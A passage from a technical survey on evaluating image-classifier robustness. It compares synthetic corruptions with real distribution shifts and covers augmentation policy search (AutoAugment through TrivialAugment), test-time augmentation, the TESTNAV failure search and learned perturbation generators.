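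To separate the two, they fitted a curve β to 78 models with ordinary training. It gives the accuracy on a shifted test, such as ImageNet-V2, that one would expect from a model's accuracy on the usual ImageNet test. A model's *effective robustness* is how far it lies above this curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{usual}}(f))$$

Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on ImageNet-V2. A specially trained model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of 2 points. If its ImageNet score were instead high enough that ordinary models with the same score also typically get 66% on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness would be zero.

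By this measure, synthetic corruptions were poor predictors of robustness to natural shifts. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and to natural shifts was 0.24 for ImageNet-V2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, though it was higher for two collections of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. Most special training methods gave no effective robustness on the natural collections. Training on much larger datasets sometimes did, but the benefit was small. In the best case on ImageNet-V2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

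The difference in method may explain much of the gap between 0.24 and the 0.857 that Laugros and colleagues report for the same two tests. They correlate plain accuracy drops, and although they say their models have comparable clean accuracy, the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a far larger network trained on extra web images. Differences in general quality could therefore still account for part of the correlation. They could also explain why ImageNet-V2 is the exception. Among the ordinary models that Taori and colleagues tested, clean accuracy predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly, so any corruption set whose scores closely follow clean accuracy should also predict it well.

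In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed an early version of these conclusions. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, and compared models' errors on these photographs with those on the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 training | Error on synthetic blurs | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
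| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Noise augmentation | 62% | 56.9% |
| Pretraining on ten times more labelled data | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real photographs. Clean accuracy can't explain the result for DeepAugment with AugMix, because that model makes slightly more errors on clean images than the standard one (24.2% against 23.9%). However, its gain was 20 points on synthetic blur and only 7 points on real blur.

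The same model also cut the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", but their other experiments don't support such a broad claim. They trained classifiers on storefront photographs from North America and tested them on ones from France, where the standard model's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French error by 1.3 points and DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and hidden parts, no method helped much more than it did on ordinary images.

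Most of this disagreement is about which natural changes to count. Real blur damages an image in much the same way as synthetic blur, and a painting changes the texture, as many augmentations do. But noise and blur don't imitate the different architecture of French shopfronts or the odd angles of objects in ObjectNet. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points. So training on synthetic changes can help with natural ones, but an average over fifteen corruptions is still a poor guide to natural shifts in general.

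### Real fog, snow and night

Driving images allow a more direct test, because several ImageNet-C corruptions imitate weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities in ordinary weather. The test images were Cityscapes images with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness from the ACDC dataset. For each class, the researchers divided the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two regions cover, then averaged the results over classes.

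| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow well, even though it looks quite unlike it. Synthetic fog does not predict performance in real fog well, and the frost corruption, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, does so much better. A corruption's name and appearance are therefore unreliable grounds for including it. The weak result for brightness at night is less surprising, since the ImageNet-C operation lightens pictures rather than darkening them.

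The overall correlation of 0.759 is too weak to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect images of difficult conditions. It accounts for about 58% of the variation between models, and the correlation of 0.349 for fog accounts for about 12%. Unlike Taori and colleagues, they also don't adjust for clean performance, so part of the overall correlation may only reflect that better models do better everywhere. General quality can't explain all of it, though, because it should then have produced strong correlations for fog and brightness too.

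Even if scores on synthetic and real corruptions correlated perfectly, an evaluator could use the synthetic scores only to compare models, not to estimate how well each would do on real data. Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% in synthetic fog and 40%, 38% and 36% in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but the first model's synthetic score is 30 points higher than its real one. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark that includes 61 models for locating objects in images, found that models' average scores on the ordinary corruptions and on the depth-aware 3D ones correlate very strongly. It therefore recommends comparing models on the ordinary set, which takes fewer resources to run. Yet some of the 3D corruptions, including two motion blurs, made the models fail almost completely, which an evaluator could not have predicted from a ranking on the ordinary set.

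A correlation also doesn't show that training on a corruption will help in the condition it predicts. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked accuracy on several natural collections better than accuracy under most other corruptions did. But models trained on those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on those collections. A carmaker could reasonably use synthetic snow to shortlist segmentation models similar to those in the driving study. It would still need photographs of real snow to estimate how often the chosen model fails, and photographs of real fog even to shortlist models for fog.

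### Using the whole severity curve

The driving study used a single severity. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, measured how accuracy changes over a range of severities. Their aim was also different. They wanted to predict a network's *generalization gap*, the difference between its accuracy on its training data and on new, unperturbed data of the same kind. A network that has memorised its training images may get all of them right but fail when they change slightly.

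A *perturbation response curve* plots accuracy on perturbed training images against severity. To turn it into one number, the researchers rescale severity α to run from 0 to 1 and add up the accuracy A from zero to each severity:

$$C(\alpha) = \int_0^{\alpha} A(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{Gi} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left(\alpha - C(\alpha)\right)d\alpha}{\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha}$$

A network that is always right has C(α) = α and a *Gi-score* of 0. The score is named after the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is calculated in a similar way. It gives more weight to failures at low severity. Suppose one network gets everything right up to the middle of the severity range and nothing right after that, while another drops to 50% accuracy at the slightest perturbation and stays there. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but their Gi-scores are 0.25 and 0.50. A second measure, the *Pal-score*,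 compares the area under C over the top 60% of severities with the area over the bottom 10%.

Schiff and colleagues tested the scores on 550 image classifiers, in eight groups, from a 2020 competition. Nearly all the classifiers had almost perfect accuracy on their training data, so training accuracy didn't help distinguish them. The competition graded each measure by how much information it gives about the generalization gap beyond what settings such as network depth already give.

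The most useful perturbation tested was blending a training image with another one, with severity measured as the second image's share of the blend. It predicted the gap better than Gaussian noise did, even though no camera produces such blends. With blends of images from the same class, the Gi-score got an average grade of 21.41. Accuracy at the strongest blend alone, half of each image, got 17.48, so the rest of the curve adds information. The competition's winning entry, which combined accuracy on blended images with a measure of how well the network separates the classes, got 21.43.

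The paper reports that its new scores beat the winner on five of the eight groups, but that count uses the best of several versions for each group. The single version that averages 21.41 wins on four and loses on four. Combining this Gi-score with accuracy at the half-and-half blend gave the best overall result, 23.62.

In a second experiment, they trained networks with varying amounts of rotation, shifting or colour change and used the scores to predict how well each network would cope with the same change on test images. The Gi-score predicted this better than average accuracy over the curve in 15 of 16 comparisons. For rotation with one type of network, the Gi-score's grade was 41.54, compared with 27.61 for average accuracy. It is not obvious why the advantage is so large, because the range runs from a strong rotation one way to a strong rotation the other. If a network copes equally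 well with both directions, the Gi-score as defined above is just one minus the average accuracy.

Computing the curves requires no test labels or further training. In the main experiments, it took only predictions on about 23,000 perturbed training images and finished well within the competition's five-minute limit. Schiff and colleagues have no theory of when the scores should work, and they tested them only on images. Their first experiment also predicts accuracy on new images of a familiar kind, so it doesn't show whether a response curve could predict performance in real fog or at night.

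## Automatic search over a fixed list of operations

In searched families, an algorithm chooses which operations to combine or how strongly to apply them. Researchers first built such searches for training, to find the combination that produces the most accurate model. They have since used them in testing to find combinations that make a finished model fail.

### Searching for accuracy

In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) started from 16 operations. They took 14 from a popular Python image library, using every function that turns one image into another. These shear, shift or rotate a picture, or change its colours, contrast, brightness or sharpness. The other two are Cutout, which blanks out a square, and SamplePairing, which blends in a second image.

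The search combines these operations into *sub-policies*, which are pairs of operations applied in a fixed order. Each operation has a probability (11 possible values) and a strength (10 possible values). One sub-policy found for photographs of house numbers shears the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. So an image gets both changes 72% of the time, only the shear 18%, only the inversion 8%, and neither 2%.

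A full policy has five sub-policies and therefore ten operations, so the number of possible policies is

$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

There are too many possible policies to try them all, so Cubuk and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward. A small network called the controller proposes a policy by making 30 choices in turn: an operation, a probability and a strength for each of the policy's ten slots. A small image classifier then trains from scratch, with one of the policy's five sub-policies applied at random to each training image. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images is the reward, which is used to update the controller so that it makes high-reward choices more often. After testing about 15,000 policies, they merged the best five into one policy with 25 sub-policies and used it to train full-sized networks.

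The CIFAR-10 search used only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images to save time, but it still took about 5,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), or about 20 minutes per policy. The ImageNet search used 6,000 images and took 15,000 GPU hours.

The resulting policies cut the CIFAR-10 error of Wide-ResNet-28-10, a common network for small images, from 3.9% to 2.6%, and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%. For CIFAR-10, the search mostly chose colour changes but almost never inverted the colours. For house numbers, inversion was among the operations it chose most often, which makes sense because a number stays the same in any colour.

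The search's share of the gain is harder to determine. Cubuk and colleagues also trained networks with random policies, which gave an average error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10, and they consider this an appreciable improvement on the default 3.9%. However, their CIFAR-10 training also applies Cutout as a separate step, and Cutout without any policy already gives 3.1%. The random policies may therefore have added nothing, and the whole further drop to 2.6% may be due to the search.

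### Cutting the search to almost nothing

Most of AutoAugment's cost comes from training a new classifier for every candidate policy. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, avoided this by training a network once on part of the training data and then applying the candidate policies to the rest. They look for the policy

$$\mathcal{T}_* = \underset{\mathcal{T}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathcal{R}\left(\theta^* \mid \mathcal{T}(D_A)\right)$$

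where θ* is the trained network, D_A is the part of the data it has not seen, and R is its accuracy on those images after policy T has altered them. If the network still recognises the altered images, the policy has probably left their labels intact. Lim and colleagues repeat this for five different splits of the data, try 200 candidates in each of two rounds, and merge the ten best from every round.

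The search took 3.5 GPU hours on CIFAR-10 and 450 on ImageNet. AutoAugment's search took about 1,400 times as long on CIFAR-10, although its older processor accounts for some of the difference. Accuracy was usually about the same as AutoAugment's. The largest loss was on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the biggest network had an error of 11.7% compared with AutoAugment's 10.7%.

In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), who included most of the AutoAugment team, then reduced the policy itself to two numbers, N and M. The program draws N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at the same strength, M. With only two numbers to choose, a researcher can train the real network with several combinations and keep the best. For CIFAR-100, the team tried two values of N and four of M.

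They also showed that searching on a small network to save compute can mislead, because the best strength rose with the size of the network and the number of training images. On CIFAR-100, a narrow network did best with one operation at strength 2, while a network of the same design but five times as wide did best with two operations at strength 14. This may explain why AutoAugment helped large networks so little. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.0% to 84.4%, while RandAugment raised it to 85.0%.

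*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the last two numbers as well. For each training image, the program picks one operation and a strength from 0 to 30, both at random.

The table gives the accuracies from the original papers, for Wide-ResNet-28-10 on the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The compute figure for RandAugment is an estimate by Müller and Hutter.

| Method | What the search chooses | Cost of the search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
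|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | Nothing | None | 96.1% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| AutoAugment | Operations, probabilities, strengths | 5,000 GPU hours (CIFAR), 15,000 (ImageNet) | 97.4% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| Fast AutoAugment | Operations, probabilities, strengths | 3.5 GPU hours (CIFAR), 450 (ImageNet) | 97.3% | 82.7% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | Number of operations, one shared strength | 4 to 80 ordinary training runs | 97.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
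| TrivialAugment | Nothing | None | 97.5% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

Part of TrivialAugment's lead in the last row comes from the training setup. With default augmentation alone, Müller and Hutter got 77.2% on ImageNet, almost a percentage point more than the older default in the table. In *Sample-aware RandAugment*, Xiao, Yu and Yu (2025) retrained ResNet-50 with RandAugment for 270 passes through the data instead of the original 180, and its accuracy rose to 78.06%, level with TrivialAugment.

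Most of TrivialAugment's lead over RandAugment on CIFAR-100 comes from a wider range of strengths, which people set by hand. TrivialAugment scores 84.3% with the wider range and 83.5% with RandAugment's range, while RandAugment itself scores 83.3%.

Even so, TrivialAugment, which uses no search, matched AutoAugment, whose search took thousands of GPU hours. AutoAugment's random policies had done clearly worse than its searched ones, but TrivialAugment probably did better than those random policies partly because it adds more variety. A random AutoAugment policy is a limited set of pairs of operations that stays the same throughout training, whereas TrivialAugment draws a new operation and strength every time. In the RandAugment experiments, average accuracy also rose as the list of available operations grew.

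Those experiments also measured what each operation contributes. Adding rotation to a random subset of the other operations raised a small network's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and adding shearing raised it by 0.9. Most colour changes did nothing, and posterising, which reduces the number of shades, lowered accuracy by 0.3. AutoAugment favoured colour changes on the same dataset, possibly because it worked on top of default flips and crops, which already vary the geometry. These experiments left those defaults out.

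### Where the search for accuracy stands now

Recent methods mostly adjust the strengths of the operations while the model trains. The method by Xiao and colleagues alters an image more strongly if the network already classifies it confidently. It needs no separate search and reaches 78.31% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, against 78.30% for the best searched method in their comparison. In their tests on newer designs, such differences were small compared with the benefit of augmenting at all. The accuracy of Swin-T, a small vision transformer, rose from 74.7% to 78.8% with RandAugment and to 79.3% with the new method.

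*Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) pauses training every five passes through the data to measure how accuracy on held-out images falls as each operation gets stronger, which in effect gives a perturbation response curve for every operation. It then caps each operation at the strength where the model keeps a chosen share of its accuracy. In the usual CIFAR-10 setup, Ctrl-A scored 97.53% and TrivialAugment 97.60%. Christensen and colleagues found that this setup hides differences between methods because it includes a large Cutout square, which already provides much of the benefit of augmentation. Without Cutout and with longer training, Ctrl-A reached 98.20% and TrivialAugment 97.89%.

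Here too, the list of operations mattered about as much as the algorithm. Revising RandAugment's standard set of operations and strengths raised TrivialAugment's accuracy by 0.38 points, and replacing TrivialAugment with the new method on the revised set added another 0.31.

*ActiveAugment* (Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) compared augmentation methods on natural and medical images, with at most 800 training images. On the natural images, AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment performed about equally well. The paper's own method picks, for each image, the operation that the model currently handles worst. It did slightly but consistently better than the other three on test images altered with the operations used in training. The gain was smaller for an operation left out of training.

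### What a policy tuned on clean images does for damaged ones

AutoAugment's search selected policies for accuracy on ordinary images, but Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that the resulting policy also protects against damage. They removed its brightness and contrast operations, because both are also corruptions in the test, then trained a network with the remaining operations and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the mCE, which uses the default network as its baseline.

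| Training | Average of 15 corruptions | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77 | 54 | 90 | 82 | 73 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 83 | 83 | 72 | 57 | 90 | 98 |
| AutoAugment | 86 | 86 | 95 | 95 | 71 | 64 |

AutoAugment helped on every corruption except pixelation. Training on Gaussian noise helped a lot with other noise but seriously hurt performance under fog and reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this by spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so a network that trains on it learns to rely on broad patches of light and dark, which fog and low contrast change.

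The explanation works less well in the other direction. Training a network on artificial noise with the same frequency profile as fog reduced its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%.

AutoAugment's result is strong evidence that a varied policy can help with corruptions outside its list of operations, but some of those corruptions closely resemble operations on the list. Yin and colleagues report removing only the brightness and contrast operations, and the policy for CIFAR-10 often uses two others that change contrast. The benefit was less consistent on ImageNet, where accuracy under zoom blur fell from 36.6% to 34.0%. This fits the small advantage that Mintun and colleagues later found for AutoAugment on unfamiliar corruptions.

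### Choosing copies to average at test time

Test-time augmentation averages predictions over perturbed copies of an input, so it also needs a policy for choosing those copies. *Greedy Policy Search* (2020) builds the policy from stored predictions that the model makes on held-out images under every candidate sub-policy. The search starts with an empty policy and repeatedly adds the sub-policy whose stored predictions most improve the average, until the policy has the desired length. The selection takes little compute because the network does not have to run again.

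Suppose there are two images and three candidates. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the right answer and the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, which is higher for better predictions.

| Copies averaged | Image 1 | Image 2 | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.14 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.45 | −1.16 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.31 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.425 | −1.14 |
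| A and C | 0.55 | 0.65 | −1.03 |

The program picks A first. It then adds C, the candidate that does worst on its own, because C does well on the image where A does badly.

The actual method uses a calibrated version of this score, which first rescales the model's confidence to fit the data. Averaging tends to make predictions less confident, so comparing policies by the uncalibrated score would be unfair. Plain accuracy is too noisy to use instead, because adding one more copy to the average changes few answers.

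Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, found that averaging predictions over altered copies of an input can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones even when overall accuracy improves. If averaging corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and makes 40 others wrong, accuracy rises by two percentage points, but the users who receive those 40 answers are worse off. A plain average gives every copy the same weight, even one whose crop has cut off most of the object. Shanmugam and colleagues learn from data how to combine the predictions, and report consistent improvements over existing methods of combining them.

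The same thing happens with text. In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022), using one altered copy of each text introduced more errors than it corrected, for every operation the researchers tried. Averaging over four copies made with the same operation improved accuracy. The researchers suspected the copies tend to agree when an alteration helps and disagree when it hurts, so the errors partly cancel.

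Anyone testing a system that uses such averaging should therefore measure the net effect and also count the answers that change in each direction.

### Searching for failures

A search for accuracy favours perturbations that produce a better model. Fast AutoAugment even scores a policy by how well a trained network performs on data perturbed by that policy. An evaluator who wants to know where a model fails instead needs perturbations that make it perform badly.

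Some training methods already search in this direction. AugMix blends altered copies of each image using random weights. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random operations but searches for the blending weights that most increase the network's *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises, and trains the network on the resulting images. With a new normalisation layer, this beat earlier methods by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.7 on ImageNet-C, and training on ImageNet took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix. Without the new layer, the gain over AugMix was small.

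Harder examples are not always better for training, though. An earlier method, Adversarial AutoAugment, rewards policies that lower training accuracy and trains on eight altered copies of each image. TrivialAugment did about as well when Müller and Hutter also gave it eight copies per image, scoring 98.0% against 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 84.6% against 84.5% on CIFAR-100.

In testing, a search for failures also needs a limit on how much it may change the input. Otherwise it can raise every severity to the maximum and make the input unrecognisable. The model will fail on such inputs, but those failures don't measure its robustness. The search for accuracy has a partial safeguard, because a policy that changes inputs so much that their labels no longer apply usually produces a worse model and so gets a low reward.

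ActiveAugment shows how preferring hard operations can go wrong. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi state that their method assumes, without checking, that the operations preserve the label. They cite digit recognition as a task where mirroring can destroy the label, yet their experiments on handwritten digits include flips. Flipping became the method's most frequent choice across their natural-image datasets, which include the digits. A flip may be hard because the model has a real weakness or because a flipped 2 can look like a 5, and the method's score cannot distinguish these causes.

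### TESTNAV

Arif and colleagues deal with this by giving TESTNAV two goals. For each combination of severities θ, it measures how far the model's score falls and how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the originals:

$$\delta(\theta) = \max\left(\psi(D) - \psi(T_\theta),\ 0\right), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \phi(T_\theta, D)$$

D is the clean test set, and T_θ is the same set after perturbation. ψ is the model's score on the task, such as accuracy, and φ is a measure of fidelity. When δ and ρ are both high, the model does much worse on inputs that have changed little.

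No single combination is best on both. TESTNAV therefore looks for the *Pareto front*, which contains every combination that no other combination beats. One combination beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. Take four combinations:

| Combination | Drop in accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 0.95 |
| B | 30 points | 0.80 |
| C | 25 points | 0.70 |
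| D | 60 points | 0.40 |

B does more damage than C and keeps the inputs closer to the originals, so the Pareto front consists of A, B and D. TESTNAV sets no fixed limit on fidelity. It shows how much more damage each further loss of fidelity allows, and the evaluator decides how much distortion is acceptable.

The search uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm:

1. It picks 110 combinations at random and measures both goals for each.
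2. It creates new combinations by mixing the severities of existing ones and making random changes, rounded to whole levels.
3. It measures any combination that it has not seen before.
4. It ranks old and new combinations together. Those that nothing beats come first, then those that only the first group beats, and so on.
5. It keeps the best 110. Where it must choose within a group, it prefers combinations that differ most from the others in their two scores, so that the search does not settle on one part of the front.
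6. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Arif and colleagues tested this on four tasks, each with four operations at six levels. A vision transformer classified 10,000 small photographs altered by speckle noise, frosted-glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation. A language model judged whether two questions meant the same thing after changes to synonyms, spelling, contractions and punctuation. In the other two tasks, the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, a small code model wrote programs from prompts with typing errors and altered capitals, spaces and line breaks.

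They evaluated all 1,296 combinations for each task, so they knew the true fronts. Each front is small, with 12 to 30 combinations. Of the 27 combinations on one of the image fronts, 18 use at least two operations, so a test like ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions one at a time, would miss all of them.

To compare search methods, they tracked the share of the front each had found after every new combination, and took the area under that curve. This is roughly the average share found over the search, so a search in random order should score about 0.5. The greedy search repeatedly changes one severity by one level, keeps the best change, and restarts when it gets stuck. The simple genetic search evolves combinations as TESTNAV does. Both rate a combination by the lower of its two scores.

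| Task | Fidelity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Simple genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Photographs | KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Question pairs | chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| Question pairs | BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval | chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
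| HumanEval | BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP | chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP | BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV is clearly the best method on photographs. On text and code it comes first in only one of six rows, although it always beats random search. Arif and colleagues suggest that TESTNAV helps when the front is broad, because it is designed to keep varied combinations. The photograph results fit this explanation, but the greedy search wins on MBPP under BERT-F1, which has the largest front, with 30 combinations.

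The comparison may also slightly favor TESTNAV, because the researchers chose its settings after 5,120 trial runs on these same four tasks and gave the simple genetic search the settings that suited TESTNAV. The HumanEval results are based on little data. The code model solves only 23% of the 164 problems without perturbation, so at most about 38 can contribute to the measured drop.

TESTNAV had to try between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find the whole front. At the upper end, that is about 1,160 of the 1,296, and an evaluator might as well run them all. A search should be more useful with longer lists, since eight operations at six levels give about 1.7 million combinations, but Arif and colleagues didn't test spaces of that size.

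They also ran the search with each goal alone. Searching only for damage worked badly, with areas between 0.185 and 0.384, which confirms that a search for failures needs some measure of fidelity. Searching only for fidelity gave areas between 0.612 and 0.771, and the top of that range is higher than any of TESTNAV's results. They conclude that both goals are necessary, but for at least one task and measure, the fidelity-only search found the front sooner than TESTNAV did.

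Another shortcut from software testing worked less well. Some researchers choose test inputs by how many of a network's neurons they activate or how unusual they look compared with the training data. On photographs under SSIM, the search reached 90% of the front when guided by the best of seven such signals and 50% when guided by the worst, while TESTNAV reached 99%. Under KID, the best signal matched TESTNAV.

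### How the fidelity measure changes the result

The front depends on how the evaluator measures fidelity. SSIM compares each perturbed photograph with its original, while KID measures how statistically similar the whole collection of perturbed photographs is to the clean collection. For the photographs, the SSIM and KID fronts each contain 27 combinations, but their make-up differs.

| Number of operations combined | Front under SSIM | Front under KID |
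|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 4 |
| Two | 12 | 7 |
| Three | 4 | 14 |
| Four | 2 | 2 |

An evaluator who uses SSIM would conclude that single operations and pairs are the most informative tests of this model, but with KID, combinations of three seem most informative for the same model and images. Neither measure is wrong, but evaluators who report only one front should state which measure produced it.

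None of these measures checks whether the correct answer has stayed the same. For text, chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and BERT-F1 compares a language model's internal representations of the words, so both can stay high when changing one word changes the correct answer. If the tested model then gives the new correct answer, TESTNAV counts it as a failure. An evaluator should check the combinations on the front by hand or with a separate judge before treating them as weaknesses. Each front has at most 30 combinations, so checking a sample from each is feasible.

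### Operations that are not on the list

A search over a fixed list can't find an operation outside it, even with a larger budget or a better algorithm. AutoAugment could choose among 10³² policies, but they all draw on the same 16 operations, most of which were included because a software library offered them. Arif and colleagues name the restriction to predefined operations and severities as a limitation of TESTNAV. They plan to allow continuous severities, which would give the search finer control over its existing operations but wouldn't add new ones.

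TESTNAV's image test used four operations, which were noise, blur, brightness and pixelation. The search could try all 1,296 combinations of these without trying the rotations and shifts that greatly reduced accuracy in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues. Someone would first have to add those operations to the list, or have a trained network or a language model propose new ones.

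## Perturbations generated by networks and language models

A network can learn a perturbation from examples, and a language model can write one as a short program, so evaluators do not have to define every perturbation themselves. But a generator can produce images that no longer show the labelled object, so each method needs some way to keep the label correct.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What protects the label |
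|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perturbation set | Pairs of clean and changed images | A generator that changes new images in similar ways | Only the choice of training pairs |
| Images altered against a model | Labelled images and the model under test | Versions that the model finds harder | A vote among pretrained models |
| Diffusion model with a strength setting | A class and a description of the change | New images at graded severities | An automatic filter that people have tested |
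| Diffusion model steered towards failure | A class and the model under test | New images that the model gets wrong | People who judge the images |
| Language model as selector | A description of the setting and a list of corruptions | A shorter list | The choice of corruptions |
| Language model as programmer | A request, sometimes with example programs | Code that alters training images | Indirectly, the accuracy of a model trained on the result |

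### Learning from pairs of images

Some changes are easy to photograph but hard to write as a formula, such as moving a lamp in a furnished room. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, one clean and one changed. They train a generator g that takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z and produces a changed image. Different values of z give different changes. The perturbation set for x is everything the generator can produce while z stays within a chosen size:

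$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\,g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The limit ε works like a maximum severity. Because the set is defined exactly, standard methods for finding a model's worst case can search over values of z instead of pixel changes.

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, a second network takes both images of a pair and summarises the change as z, and the generator rebuilds the changed image from the clean one and z. The training also penalises values of z that would be unlikely given the clean image alone. After training, random values of z should therefore give plausible changes.

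According to Wong and Kolter, a learned set should contain a close match for every real changed image, which matters for worst-case tests, and random draws from it should often resemble real changes, which matters for augmentation. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained generator of this type has both properties. In their test on small photographs, the average squared pixel error was 0.005 for the closest match and 0.029 for a random draw.

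That test used twelve of the fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. Training the generator took 22 hours on one graphics card. The generator learned to produce images in between the corruptions, so it could move gradually from fog through defocus blur to pixelation. Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers in several ways. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the worst image that a search found in the learned set, at the largest of three limits.

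| Training | Clean images | The twelve corruptions | Three other corruptions | Worst case in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 16.8% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst-case images from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

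Training on random images from the generator worked better than training on the corrupted images it had learned from, by about three to five points in the first three columns, perhaps because the generated images are more varied. The last column favours the bottom two rows, since the same generator supplied both their training images and the test images. The "three other corruptions" are a weak test of transfer because they come from the ImageNet-C tuning set, which resembles the main fifteen corruptions.

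The generator in this experiment learned from operations that people had already programmed. A second experiment used real changes in lighting, from about a thousand scenes each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the materials in the picture. Training on the generator's worst cases gave 35.4% accuracy on the hardest lighting in the learned set, against 27.1% for training on the real photographs. On ordinary photographs with varied lighting, however, training on the real photographs gave higher accuracy, 45.2% against 41.7%.

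This method does not check the label of a generated image. Wong and Kolter choose ε just large enough for the perturbation set to cover every changed image in a held-out sample, and they note that the set may then also include unwanted changes. Their proofs do not limit how far the most extreme generated image can be from real ones. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, which makes sense when training a model to resist attacks but is riskier in a test.

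People also still decide which changes to collect. (Viewmaker networks learn perturbations without such pairs.)

### Altering images until a model fails

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, add the missing check and tailor the perturbations to the model being tested. Their program starts from a labelled test image and changes it in small steps with the image generator VQGAN, each time in the direction that increases the tested model's loss. After each step, three pretrained models classify the image: CLIP, CoCa (another model trained on images and text) and a ConvNeXt classifier trained to resist attacks. If at least two still give the original label, the program continues, for at most 50 steps. Otherwise it returns to the last accepted image and stops.

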